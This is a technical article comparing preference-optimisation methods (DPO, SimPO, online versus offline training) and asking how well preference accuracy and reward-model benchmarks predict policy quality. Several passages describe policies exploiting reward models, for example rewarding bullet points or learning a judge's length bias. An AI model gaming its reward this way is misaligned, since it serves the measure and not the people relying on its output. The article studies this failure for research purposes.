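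A ranking loss hardly responds to such a shift because it depends only on differences between scores. In one Llama 2 run that ended in gibberish, adding the offset alone to the starting model lowered the average log-probability of chosen responses by 14.5 nats per token and that of rejected responses by 15.2. With these average shifts, a pair that began at −1.2 and −1.5 nats per token would end at −15.7 and −16.7. Its margin would grow from 0.3 to 1.0, a success by every internal measure based on the gap, but a typical token of the chosen response would have a probability of about one in 6.6 million.

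The lost probability can collect on a single token if that token's output vector points in the direction of the offset. In this run, the token was "Conf". At a typical position in a rejected response, the starting model's most likely token led "Conf" by 17.5 nats, but the offset raised "Conf" by more than that, making it the most likely token almost everywhere. "Conf" received 97% of the lost probability, and 99% of the sampled responses were repetitive or nearly empty.

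Li and colleagues tested whether the offset causes the collapse, using a model they had trained on ranked lists of driving decisions. Adding its offset to an untrained copy of the model made the same token dominate on every held-out prompt, while random shifts of equal size did not. Subtracting half of the offset's effect from the collapsed model reduced the share of degenerate responses on 60 prompts from 100% to zero. With the same loss, 14 of 17 different starting models collapsed. (These 17 models are separate from the 17 UltraFeedback runs.)

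How far a loss drives this process depends partly on when it stops pushing the two responses apart. Once the margin, scaled by $\beta$, reaches 5, the gradient on a pair is about 1% of its value at a margin of zero. Li and colleagues convert the margin at this point into nats per token, which they call the loss's demand. The responses in their pairs average 182 tokens.

| Loss | Calculation | Demand (nats per token) |
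|---|---|---|
| Per-token ranking, $\beta = 0.12$ | $5/0.12$ | 42 |
| SimPO, $\beta = 2$, $\gamma = 1$ | $(5+1)/2$ | 3.0 |
| SimPO, $\beta = 2.5$, $\gamma = 1$ | $(5+1)/2.5$ | 2.4 |
| DPO, $\beta = 0.1$ | $5/(0.1 \times 182)$ | 0.3 |

DPO requires only a small margin per token because it sums over the response, which spreads the required margin over many tokens. The reference model does not protect DPO from collapse. When Li and colleagues added a reference model to the per-token loss, the policy still collapsed, and its win rate with Skywork was 26% at the standard budget and 17% at triple that budget.

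DPO's advantage may therefore depend on its settings. With $\beta = 0.01$ and responses of the same length, its demand would be about 2.7, higher than SimPO's in the runs from base models. Mahadik and colleagues found that 0.01 worked best at every model size on their main dataset, so a high demand does not always produce a poor policy.

Demand also fails to explain SimPO's results. SimPO's demand is far below that of the per-token loss, yet its win rates were lower. At the standard budget, the lost probability spread over thousands of unlikely tokens rather than concentrating on one, and the policy wrote strings of unrelated words. Ordinary checks for repetition missed this, flagging only 0.7% of responses. Adding SimPO's offset to the starting model did not reproduce the damage, so the damage must have a further cause, which Li and colleagues did not identify.

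### What could reconcile the two studies

The starting model is probably the most important difference. SimPO with all weights won 13% of comparisons when it started from Llama 3.1 8B, a base model, and 63% when it started from the fine-tuned Llama 3 8B. The Llama versions and SimPO settings also differed slightly, but the gap is very large. Xu and colleagues' models could already follow instructions before preference training, scoring 59.8% to 70.3% on IFEval after supervised fine-tuning alone.

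Longer training can reverse the relationship between accuracy and win rate, even from a good start. At the standard budget, the fine-tuned Llama 3 model gained 5 points of accuracy and beat its starting point 63% of the time. At triple the budget, it gained 13 points but beat its starting point only 34% of the time. Win rate rose with accuracy at first, then fell as accuracy kept rising, as Chen and colleagues also found for DPO checkpoints.

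Xu and colleagues trained on far fewer pairs. Where they report a training length for UltraFeedback, it is 5,000 steps of four pairs each, or about 20,000 pairs, compared with 47,000 and 142,000 for the two fine-tuned Llama 3 runs. Learning rates and the number of trainable weights also differ, so the pair counts don't show which policies moved further from their reference models. Distance alone doesn't settle the question either. In one of their experiments, SimPO moved 82 times as far from its reference model as DPO did, yet had the higher IFEval score on all three models.

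The correlation also depends on which methods are compared. A few very bad candidates can decide its sign, and the two studies had different kinds. The broken models in *ECHO* came from losses that push hard to widen the margin, so they had high accuracy. In the other study, ORPO was the only badly damaged method, and it had the lowest accuracy. A developer who has already removed the failures, for example by reading a few responses from each candidate, has to rank methods of similar quality. The figures for Ministral suggest that accuracy is less reliable for this.

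The external tests also measured different things. A policy can follow IFEval's rules while its writing gets worse, whereas reward models score the whole response. A third comparison helps show how much this matters, because it measured general quality, as Li and colleagues did, but started from fine-tuned or instruction-tuned models. *AMaPO* (Deng, Feng and Lei, 2025) proposed a variant of SimPO that requires a larger lead on pairs the policy ranks badly and none on pairs it already ranks well. It reported both accuracy on RM-Bench, a test for reward models, and length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 for four methods: DPO, SimPO, AlphaDPO and AMaPO.

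| Starting model | Most accurate method | Its win rate | Best win rate | Regret | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, fine-tuned | AlphaDPO | 17.2% | 24.3% (AMaPO) | 0.77 | 0.4 |
| Llama 3 8B, fine-tuned | AMaPO | 26.4% | 26.4% (AMaPO) | 0 | 0.8 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | AMaPO | 34.5% | 34.5% (AMaPO) | 0 | 1.0 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | AMaPO | 46.1% | 46.6% (AlphaDPO) | 0.08 | 0.4 |

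The correlations, calculated here from the published scores, are all positive, but four methods are too few to make them precise. Accuracy led to a good choice three times and a poor one once, when AlphaDPO and AMaPO differed in accuracy by only 0.3 points. Judged win rates can therefore agree with accuracy, so the starting model and the length of training are more likely explanations for the negative result than the type of test. This evidence is weaker because Deng and colleagues were promoting one of the four methods and may not have trained every model themselves, since their win rates for SimPO on Mistral are identical to those Meng and colleagues published.

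The choice of test pairs can matter more than the choice of study. RM-Bench divides its pairs into easy ones, where the better response also has the better style, normal ones, where the styles match, and hard ones, where the better response has the worse style. On easy pairs, DPO was the most accurate of the four methods for three of the four starting models and 0.1 points behind for the other. On hard pairs, it was the least accurate for all four models, scoring between 12.9% and 18.7%. DPO also had the lowest win rate for every model, so a developer who chose by accuracy on mostly easy pairs would usually have picked the method with the lowest win rate.

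Even on the same pairs, preference accuracy depends on the score used to rank the responses. Ranking by average log-probability per token evaluates SimPO on the score it optimises, but DPO on a different one. *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization* (Yuan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports that after DPO training, the implicit reward and the policy's log-probabilities agree on the order of a pair only about half the time.

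Yuan and colleagues trace this to pairs on which the reference model favours the rejected response. On these pairs, DPO's gradient fades before the policy ranks the responses correctly. Their method, HyPO, treats the reference margin as zero on such pairs. For the worked pair with a reference margin of −30 nats and a policy margin of −5, this makes the gradient about eight times as large. They report better results than DPO on measures based on the policy's own likelihoods and on win rates. Using a better reference model does not eliminate these pairs. A reference model already trained with SimPO still favoured the rejected response in about 45% of UltraFeedback's training pairs.

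## Choosing between offline and online training

Every method in the last comparison learned from a fixed set of pairs, so a test on held-out pairs resembled the training task. In online training, the policy learns from responses it has just written, so the test no longer resembles the task. Preference accuracy fails as a criterion more clearly here than for any other choice. Tang and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, found that offline policies ranked the dataset's pairs better than online policies did but wrote worse responses.

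### One loss, two sources of responses

The offline and online runs were designed to differ only in where the responses came from. The experiment used four preference datasets: Reddit summaries, Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons, Anthropic's harmlessness comparisons, and votes from Chatbot Arena. For each dataset, a "golden" preference model with 11 billion parameters was trained on the original labels and then relabeled every pair. The golden model stands in for human raters throughout, supplying the correct labels and judging the generated text.

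The policies had 770 million parameters and were trained with the IPO loss. In offline training, the pairs came from the relabelled dataset. In online training, the current policy generated two responses to a prompt, and a second preference model, also with 770 million parameters, picked the better one. That model was trained on the same relabelled pairs, so online training used no additional preference information.

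Tang and colleagues compared win rates at equal KL divergence from the supervised fine-tuned model, so that the comparison would not depend on how far each run had moved from that model. They measured win rate on 2,048 prompts against a strong fixed policy that they had trained online with the golden model.

At the same KL divergence, online policies generally won more often, and their peak win rate was higher on all four datasets. The lead was larger for summarisation and helpfulness than for the other two datasets. Extra tuning of the online runs can't explain the lead, because they all used one fixed configuration, while the offline results pool several learning rates, regularisation strengths and run lengths.

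Preference accuracy, however, was higher for the offline policies. Measured by implicit reward on 256 of the dataset's pairs, their accuracy rose from chance to between 60% and 70%, while the online policies stayed below about 50%. A developer with one candidate of each kind who kept the more accurate one would have kept the policy that wrote worse, for a regret of 1.

Among offline policies alone, accuracy had little correlation with win rate, so it was not useful for choosing between them. Pooling offline and online policies produces a negative correlation, but Tang and colleagues warn against concluding that better classification makes a policy write worse. A simpler explanation for the online policies' low accuracy is that online training never tries to classify a fixed set of pairs.

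### Why an online policy scores near chance

Suppose everyone ranks a prompt's four possible responses in the order A, B, C, D, and the dataset contains only one pair, with B preferred to C.

| Response | Before training | After online training | Implicit reward (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (best) | 10% | 82% | +2.1 |
| B (chosen in the dataset) | 30% | 4% | −2.0 |
| C (rejected in the dataset) | 30% | 5% | −1.8 |
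| D (worst) | 30% | 9% | −1.2 |

The trained policy beats the starting one 84.5% of the time, counting ties as half a win, but it ranks the two responses in the dataset's pair in the wrong order, by a margin of 0.2 nats.

Training has little chance to fix this. Pairs of B and C make up 18% of the sampled pairs at the start but only 0.4% by the end, because the policy has almost stopped generating either response. Their final order is mostly a side effect of updates on other responses, so accuracy over many such pairs will be close to 50%.

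Tang and colleagues describe the same process as a moving target. As soon as an online policy gets slightly better at ranking its current samples, the samples change. An offline policy trains on the same distribution of pairs throughout, so its progress on them accumulates. The offline policies also lowered the likelihood of the dataset's chosen responses more than the online ones did.

Tang and colleagues also tested each policy on pairs of its own samples, and no policy, online or offline, did significantly better than guessing. In theory, an optimal policy would rank its own samples perfectly if the golden model's preferences fit the Bradley–Terry model, so all of their policies were probably far from optimal.

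### Data coverage and data quality

Online training seems to do better mainly because a pair helps most when the policy is still likely to write something like it, and less because online training sees a wider variety of responses. To test the effect of variety, Tang and colleagues saved every pair from an online run, in order. Training offline on the pairs in that order nearly reproduces the online run, because it makes the same updates to the same starting model. When they shuffled the same pairs before training offline, the policies did little better than ordinary offline ones on three of the four datasets. Light shuffling did no harm, and performance fell only when the shuffling became heavy.

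Chatbot Arena was the only dataset where offline training on the shuffled pairs came much closer to online training, so coverage may explain most of the gap there. Coverage also explained more of the gap with larger policies. When Tang and colleagues increased the policy size to 3 and 11 billion parameters, the shuffled runs moved closer to online training on two of three datasets. Ordinary offline training caught up more slowly.

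Tang and colleagues also tested whether offline training did worse because its responses were poor. They generated new pairs with the final online policies, which had very high win rates, and had the golden model label them. Offline training on these pairs improved only slightly on the supervised fine-tuned model, so the resulting policy was far worse than the ones that generated its training data. Pairs worked better when at least one response came from the supervised fine-tuned model. For offline training, similarity to the starting policy's own responses therefore mattered more than quality.

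With a loss that only raises the likelihood of the better response, online training still beat offline training on most datasets, but training on shuffled online data now did about as well as online training. The order of the data may therefore matter only for losses that push two responses apart.

### Limits of the reversal

The accuracies were measured on training pairs, so they should not be expected to equal held-out accuracies. Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026), in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, show that results on training pairs can be misleading. They used DPO to train a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model for three epochs on Anthropic's pairs with randomly assigned labels. The training loss fell close to zero, while the loss on correctly labelled validation pairs rose. The offline policies of Tang and colleagues reached only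 60–70% accuracy on their training pairs, so they had not memorised their data to that extent.

The accuracy plots come from single runs with default settings. Each accuracy was measured on 256 pairs, so its standard error is about 3 points. This is too small to explain a gap of 10 to 20 points, but large enough that accuracies below 50% may be no different from chance. The policies were small, and the judge was a model that had also supplied the training labels. It is unknown how people would have compared the responses.

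### Larger models

Later work has mostly confirmed the win-rate part of the result. In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with DPO and varied how often the model generating the responses received the latest weights. The same reward model labelled the chat responses in every run, and a program checked the mathematics answers. The chat and mathematics columns describe separate training runs.

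| Training | Steps between refreshes | AlpacaEval 2, GPT-4 Turbo judge | AlpacaEval 2, GPT-4o judge | Mathematics (Math500) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | – | 27.3% | 21.3% | 47.4% |
| Offline DPO | Never refreshed | 53.2% | 38.3% | 53.7% |
| Semi-online DPO | 10 | 81.6% | 59.4% | 57.2% |
| Online DPO | 1 | 83.1% | 60.1% | 58.7% |

The win rates are length-controlled. Refreshing every ten steps worked almost as well as refreshing at every step, which fits the finding that light shuffling is harmless. Refreshing less often is also more efficient, since machines can generate ten steps' worth of responses in parallel.

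The 30-point gap on chat may exaggerate what a typical developer would see. The chat runs used only 1,000 prompts for 1,500 steps, about 47 passes over the data, so the offline policy trained repeatedly on the same stale pairs. In mathematics, with a pool of more than 250,000 problems, the gap was 5 points.

Mistral reached a similar conclusion in *Ministral 3* (2026), for models with 3, 8 and 14 billion parameters. Online DPO improved agreement with human preferences "significantly" over the offline version, though the report gives no figures for that comparison. It explains that some models fall into endless repetition, and during online training a looping response automatically loses. A fixed dataset may contain no such response. *Direct Preference Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization* (2026) describes a related failure in a model that must answer in a strict format.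 With weak regularisation, offline DPO could meet its margin objective while the model stopped producing valid outputs. An online method penalised each malformed output as it appeared.

### What the separate preference model contributes

Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, doubt that fresh samples are valuable in themselves. A reward model labels those samples, and it was trained on the same pairs as the offline policy, so sampling adds no information about what people prefer. They trained Pythia models to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO for both offline and online training with the same hyperparameters and three seeds. Online training still scored 10 to 12 points higher, with GPT-4o as the judge.

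They explain online training's advantage by arguing that judging a summary is simpler than writing one. Training can produce an accurate judge from limited data, and the online stage then searches only for policies that such a judge would rate highly. If so, the advantage should vanish when judging is as hard as writing. They tested two such cases. With two-word summaries, online training gained only about 1 point. It gained nothing when the reward was the number of words shared with a reference summary, a count that a judge can't compute without knowing that reference.

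Zhang and colleagues tried to separate the effect of collecting new responses from the effect of using a separate preference model to choose the winners. They trained a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model on Anthropic's data and used a larger reward model both to label preferences and to judge the results. Offline DPO had an average win rate of 63.3% over two baselines. Iterative DPO, which collects new responses from the policy in three rounds, reached 66.8% when the policy's own implicit reward chose the winners and 72.7% when a separate preference model did. On these figures, new responses account for about 3.5 points of the improvement and the separate model for about 6.

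### When offline training keeps up

A bad labeller can ruin online training. Zhang and colleagues flipped some of the training labels and measured average win rates again. Their own offline method, DP3O, uses probabilities from a separate preference model instead of yes-or-no labels.

| Method | Original labels | 30% flipped | 45% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO | 63.3% | 49.1% | 37.6% |
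| DP3O (offline) | 68.0% | 59.6% | 39.9% |
| Iterative DPO | 72.7% | 54.4% | 11.3% |

Iterative DPO got worse with each round when 45% of the labels were flipped. On a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, DP3O performed nearly as well as iterative DPO in about half the computing time.

Two other studies favour offline training. In *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026), a model with half a billion parameters supplied the labels for one with 3 billion, and offline training beat online training. *CroCo* (2026) compared the two on Danish tasks with EuroLLM-9B. Offline DPO improved the average score by about 0.6 within 200 steps and held the gain, while online DPO stayed within 0.2 of the starting model. *CroCo* attributes this to the external reward model, whose biases the online policy learns to exploit. But Lanchantin and colleagues also used an external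 reward model and got the opposite result, so that can't be the whole explanation. The reward model may have been less reliable in Danish.

Offline training sometimes matches online training only at the offline run's best checkpoint. *Preference Learning Unlocks LLMs' Psycho-Counseling Skills* (2025) used DPO to train Llama 3 models for counselling conversations. With 3 billion parameters, the online run had a higher win rate throughout. With 8 billion, it was about level with the best offline checkpoints. The win rates of both offline runs rose and then fell, while those of the online runs were steadier.

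Offline and online training can also be combined. Swamy and colleagues improved an offline DPO policy by adding a round of online DPO, with no new human labels. The 70-billion-parameter model in *Apertus 1.5* (2026), an open model family from Switzerland, was trained with offline and then online DPO. Reinforcement learning had shortened the model's responses, and the offline stage then increased their average length from 253 to 495 tokens, so a win rate with no correction for length would probably overstate the benefit of that stage.

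### Accuracy beside win rate

The accuracy part of the reversal has had much less follow-up. Lanchantin and colleagues do not report preference accuracy. Zhang and colleagues report it only for their two offline methods, where DP3O had both higher preference accuracy and a higher win rate than DPO. These methods use closely related losses and the same data, and the comparison does not show how accurate the iterative policy was.

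Developers who train online already have a reward model, and scoring new responses with it costs less than running a full benchmark. Lanchantin and colleagues chose their chat checkpoints this way, using 470 held-out prompts. They adjusted the scores for length because their policies had learned to write longer answers, which the reward model scored higher. The adjustment corrects one known bias of that reward model, but any other biases would affect both training and checkpoint selection.

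## Choosing a reward model by its accuracy

Online training needs a reward model, and a developer can often download dozens. Finding out which one trains the best policy would require a full training run with each. The developer can use far less compute by measuring every reward model's preference accuracy on a fixed set of benchmark pairs and keeping the most accurate.

A reward model is a separate network from the policy, unlike the reward implied by a DPO policy, which is less reliable on unfamiliar wording. A reward model's accuracy is harder to use as a predictor than a policy's own accuracy, because it is used to predict the quality of a policy that has not been trained yet.

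Doubts about this prediction go back to 2024. In *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained question-answering models with reward models of varying accuracy, and the moderately accurate reward models produced better policies than the most accurate ones. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2024) used an artificial reward in place of human preferences. It found that accuracy correlated weakly and positively with policy quality, and that policies trained with about equally accurate reward models differed widely in quality. Later tests cover more reward models and newer policies.

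### Picking answers and training policies

Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) built *RewardBench 2*, a benchmark of 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them unreleased requests from real users. For most prompts, the reward model has to score one good response above three bad ones, so random guessing is right 25% of the time. They then checked how well benchmark scores predict results in two uses of a reward model.

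The simpler use is best-of-N sampling, in which a policy generates several responses and the reward model picks one, with no training. Tulu 3 8B SFT, a supervised fine-tuned model from Ai2, generated 16 responses to each prompt from seven tests, including mathematics, coding and instruction following. Across 113 reward models, the benchmark score correlated at 0.87 with the average quality of the chosen responses. A high correlation is unsurprising because picking the best of 16 responses is nearly the same task as the benchmark's, which is picking the best of four.

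Malik and colleagues ran PPO from the same starting model with 17 of the reward models and averaged each resulting policy's scores on nine tests. The starting model scored 54.1, and a version trained with DPO on the same preference data as many of the reward models scored 60.3. The weakest reward models produced weaker policies, but those with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 all produced policies about as good as the DPO model, so differences in accuracy within that range mattered little.

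That result holds only for reward models that matched the policy. When the reward model started from a different fine-tuned model than the policy, or was trained on preference data unlike the PPO prompts, the resulting policy was much worse. Some of these mismatched reward models were among the benchmark's top scorers. Reward models built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct trained the Tulu 3 8B SFT policy poorly, even though both models descend from Llama 3.1 8B Base. The gap remained when Malik and colleagues changed the KL coefficient, and other reward-model benchmarks did not predict it either.

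They advise developers to copy the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model and apply it to their own model, instead of downloading the reward model. But the experiment doesn't cover reward models from unrelated families, because all 17 used the policy's tokenizer. Each policy's score also comes from its best intermediate checkpoint, which hides any collapse later in the run.

### Matching the benchmark to the task

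A benchmark can also fail because it tests the wrong skill. In *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained policies for cultural knowledge and values in several languages. They started from Tulu 3 8B SFT and used 17 reward models with GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that compares several responses to each prompt. They then tried to predict the results with M-RewardBench, a machine translation of the general-purpose RewardBench, and with CARB, their own benchmark of 8,576 prompts about ten cultures.

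Accuracy on M-RewardBench explained less than 10% of the variation in policy quality ($r^2 < 0.1$, a correlation below about 0.32), and the relationship was not statistically significant. Accuracy on CARB explained more than 60% (a correlation above about 0.77). Both comparisons used the same reward models and policies, so the difference comes from the benchmark pairs. Some of CARB's advantage may be artificial, because GPT-4o helped write its prompts and also graded most of the policies' answers.

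A benchmark that matches the task is not always enough for choosing a reward model. Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026) built *Personalized RewardBench* from pairs of good responses, only one of which suits a particular user. They used six reward models to train a small Qwen policy with PPO. The rank correlation between accuracy on the benchmark and policy quality was 0.37, compared with 0.03 and 0.14 for two earlier benchmarks of personal preferences. For best-of-16 sampling it was 0.26, compared with 0.09 for each of the earlier benchmarks.

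Ma and colleagues' results do not support their conclusion that their benchmark is a faithful predictor. With six reward models, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.89 to be significant at the 5% level. They point out that each accuracy is precise because it is measured on roughly a thousand pairs, but the uncertainty in the correlation comes mainly from having so few reward models.

### Errors that do different amounts of harm

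Accuracy gives every wrongly ranked pair the same weight. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, worked out which errors matter to policy gradient methods, the family that includes PPO. Take one prompt, and suppose the policy gives each possible response $y$ a raw score, which a softmax turns into a probability. In the simplest case, where the raw scores are independent, training changes the raw score of each response at the rate

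$$\pi(y)\,\big(r(y) - V\big), \qquad V = \sum_{y}\pi(y)\,r(y)$$

where $r(y)$ is the response's reward and $V$ is the average reward of what the policy currently writes.

A response's raw score falls if its reward is below the average, $V$. Giving a poor response a reward of −3 instead of −5 therefore does no real damage when $V$ is 0. A wrong reward also matters little if the policy almost never produces the response, because the score changes at a rate proportional to $\pi(y)$. Shang and colleagues call both kinds of error benign. Errors are harmful when a bad response gets an above-average reward and the policy already produces it fairly often.

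More surprisingly, an error in the reward model can help. The next table shows a policy that usually writes bad responses, sometimes mediocre ones and rarely excellent ones. The last two columns give the rate of change of each raw score, first with the true rewards and then with a reward model that wrongly gives the mediocre response a reward of −1.

| Response | True reward | Probability | Rate, true rewards | Rate, with the error |
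|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent | 1.0 | 1% | +0.014 | +0.020 |
| Mediocre | 0.8 | 30% | +0.372 | −0.006 |
| Bad | −1.0 | 69% | −0.386 | −0.014 |

With the true rewards, the mediocre response gains 26 times as fast as the excellent one, and the policy soon writes it almost every time. Progress then stalls because the average reward is close to 0.8 and the excellent response has become very rare. With the faulty reward model, only the excellent response gains. This model gets one of the three possible pairs wrong because it doesn't distinguish the mediocre response from the bad one, but it trains the better policy much sooner. Shang and colleagues prove that the delay under the true rewards can be arbitrarily long if the excellent response is rare enough at the start. The proof assumes a single prompt, exact gradients and a simplified policy.

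Their harm-aware accuracy turns part of this analysis into a measure. Let $y^+$ be the better response in a benchmark example, $y^-_k$ the worse ones, and $\bar V(x)$ the average score that the reward model gives to a sample of the policy's own responses. An example counts as correct if

$$\max_k\, r(x, y^-_k) < \max\big\{\, r(x, y^+),\; \bar V(x) \,\big\}$$

Harm-aware accuracy is ordinary accuracy, except that it also counts a wrong ranking as correct when every worse response scores below the policy's average. Suppose reward model A ranks 80 of 100 pairs correctly, and in all 20 of its errors the worse response scores above the policy's average. Reward model B ranks 75 correctly, but in 20 of its 25 errors the worse response scores below the average. A has the higher ordinary accuracy, 80% to 75%, but B has the higher harm-aware accuracy, 95% to 80%. The measure can be too lenient, because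 in each error it counts as correct, the better response also scores below the average. If that was the best response available, the policy will learn to avoid it.

To test the measure, Shang and colleagues trained each of four small policies with each of 13 reward models, three times per combination. Another reward model, ArmoRM, stood in for human judgement, both labelling the pairs and judging the policies. Harm-aware accuracy usually predicted the policy's improvement better than ordinary accuracy did, and usually led to a better choice of reward model. Weighting the examples by how likely the policy was to write the responses did not help consistently. But no version had a rank correlation above 0.4 with the improvement, and some correlations were negative. Disagreement between the labels and the judge can't explain these weak results, because ArmoRM provided both.

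Measuring harm-aware accuracy requires some responses from the starting policy, so it takes more work than getting a benchmark score, but far less than a training run. The same reward model can have different harm-aware accuracy for two policies, which fits the finding that a good reward model for one policy may be a poor one for another.

### Scores that are too close together

A reward model can rank every pair of responses correctly and still train a policy slowly. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that the training objective is almost flat if the reward model gives nearly the same score to all of the policy's responses, however accurate its ranking.

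The formula for the rate of change shows why. Suppose a policy writes a good and a bad response with equal probability. If the rewards are 1 and 0, the average is 0.5 and the good response's raw score rises at a rate of 0.25. If they are 0.51 and 0.49, the rate is 0.005, 50 times slower, even though both reward models are 100% accurate. With a KL penalty, the difference remains however long training runs. At $\beta = 0.05$, the value Malik and colleagues used in their main PPO runs, the best policy multiplies the odds of the good response by $e^{20}$ in the first case and by $e^{0.4}$, or about 1.5, in the second.

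Multiplying the scores by a constant would fix this example. GRPO usually does something similar by dividing the scores within each group of responses by their standard deviation, but this also magnifies meaningless differences when the responses are equally good. Benchmark accuracy doesn't reveal the problem either way, because it ignores the size of the gap between scores. The benchmark's responses also come from other models and may differ much more than the policy's do.

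In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, a paper from the company FuturixAI, Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics with eight answers per problem. In 57% of the groups of eight, the answers were all right or all wrong, so a better judge could help only in the other 43%.

One study compared two judges that share the same 27-billion-parameter base model. In groups of answers with exactly one correct answer, the company's judge gave it the highest score 59.3% of the time and the other judge 52.3%. The policy's accuracy on MATH500, a standard test, rose from 72.2% to 76.8% with the company's judge and to 75.5% with the other. The difference of 1.3 points is within the noise (p = 0.16), and each policy had only one training run. A clear lead in judge accuracy may therefore produce little or no visible gain in the policy, even when judge accuracy is measured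 on the policy's own answers.

### Judges that write before they decide

Many recent reward models are generative, which means that a language model reads two responses and writes a verdict, often after reasoning. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, October 2026) compares judges that reason before giving a verdict with judges that give only the verdict, and tests whether the more accurate kind trains better policies for creative writing. A 32-billion-parameter model trained on Reddit votes for stories supplied the labels for both kinds and later rated the policies.

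The reasoning judges were more accurate than the verdict-only judges on pairs of human-written stories at all five sizes, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Raychev and colleagues then trained policies with online DPO in eight matched settings. In seven of them, the less accurate verdict-only judge produced the better policy at its peak. Across all eight, the policies trained with verdict-only judges led by an average of 126 Elo points, equivalent to winning about 67% of comparisons.

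The same thing happened between checkpoints of a single judge. A 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge's accuracy rose from 59.7% to 82.3% over 300 training steps, but the checkpoint from step 250, at 79.2%, trained a better policy than the final one. Choosing a reward model's checkpoint by accuracy can therefore go wrong in the same way as choosing a policy's.

Raychev and colleagues suggest that the policy's stories became unlike the human ones on which they measured accuracy, and that the reasoning judges handled the change worse. They did not measure the judges' accuracy on the new stories, but the timing is consistent with their explanation. With reasoning judges, the two smallest policies peaked near the end of the 460 steps, while the 4B policy peaked at about step 320 and the 8B policy at about step 130. More capable policies may have found the judges' weaknesses sooner.

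There are good reasons to be cautious about the reversal:

- The two kinds of judge differed in training method as well as format, so reasoning itself may not be the cause.
- The model that rated the policies was also a verdict-only Qwen model, and may share tastes with the verdict-only judges.
- When a different and much larger Qwen model compared the best stories from two of the settings, the verdict-only side won 42 of 80 comparisons, which is close to even.
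- In one setting, 94% of the stories from the verdict-only side's best checkpoint had the same opening line, so a high rating did not mean varied writing.

Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *R-Align*, looked to the judges' reasons to explain the difference. They trained the same 8-billion-parameter Qwen policy with each of two generative judges that had nearly equal accuracy. They then used Gemini 3 Pro to check whether the reasons behind each correct verdict matched a reference explanation. The last three rows of the table show the share of correct verdicts whose reasons did not match.

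| | Qwen3-14B | RRM-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on HelpSteer3 | 74.1% | 74.7% |
| Accuracy on RewardBench 2, as pairs | 87.9% | 88.5% |
| Accuracy on PPE-Preference | 65.2% | 65.1% |
| Unsound reasons, HelpSteer3 | 40.0% | 59.0% |
| Unsound reasons, RewardBench 2 | 20.1% | 36.7% |
| Unsound reasons, PPE-Preference | 36.9% | 62.4% |

The policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving, while the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed even though its reward rose steadily. If a judge picks the right answer because it has bullet points, it will reward bullet points during training, and the policy will learn to use them.

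Lai and colleagues propose a fidelity score, the share of pairs for which a judge gives both the correct verdict and sound reasons. Across the judges they tested, the correlation with the policy's average score was 0.92 to 0.96 for fidelity and only 0.22 to 0.38 for accuracy, depending on the benchmark. Most of that difference comes from one judge, RRM-32B. For the other six, correlations calculated here from the published scores are 0.81 to 0.92 for fidelity and 0.65 to 0.81 for accuracy. Lai and colleagues trained four of those six themselves, two of them specifically to give sound reasons.

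A developer choosing by accuracy would have done well in this study. The most accurate judge on HelpSteer3 and RewardBench 2 also trained the best policy, and it tied for the highest accuracy on PPE-Preference. Accuracy's correlation was weak because the danger of one judge in the middle of the ranking, RRM-32B, was not apparent from its accuracy. That would matter a great deal to a developer choosing only between RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B, because RRM-32B was more accurate on two of the three benchmarks.

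The fidelity score applies only to judges that write reasons. It also depends on Gemini 3 Pro, which both wrote the reference explanations and checked the answers against them, although it worked from human reviews when writing the explanations for HelpSteer3.

### Accuracy as a floor

Accuracy still matters, because a judge that is barely better than guessing can do real damage. Tamber, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *PrivacyAlign*, trained three small models to act as assistants that protect private information in messages and posts. People compared pairs of responses and marked any that leaked private details or left out something the task needed. A response is clean if it does neither.

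The judges had to predict whether people preferred the first response, the second or neither. Before training on the human labels, they were right 43–52% of the time, which Tamber and colleagues describe as near chance. Using one of these untrained judges as the reward made the policy worse than it had been at the start. The table shows the results when the judge was either trained on the labels or left untrained but given instructions that included people's comments on two earlier responses to the same prompt.

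| Model | Judge accuracy, untrained | Judge accuracy, trained | Clean responses at the start | With the trained judge | With human comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 43% | 77% | 18.9% | 25.8% | 27.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 48% | 77% | 13.3% | 18.4% | 28.1% |
| Nemotron 3 Nano 4B | 52% | 83% | 19.1% | 26.1% | 32.6% |

Both approaches turned a harmful reward into a useful one. The comparison can't establish the minimum accuracy needed, because it includes no judges with accuracies between 52% and 77%.

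A judge with near-chance accuracy may be worse than random rewards. When Agnihotri and Kapoor rewarded mathematics answers at random as a control, the policy's accuracy changed by only +0.65 points, which is within the noise. Random rewards don't consistently favor any kind of answer, so their effects largely cancel. A weak judge's mistakes probably follow a pattern, such as favoring longer messages, and the policy can learn that pattern.

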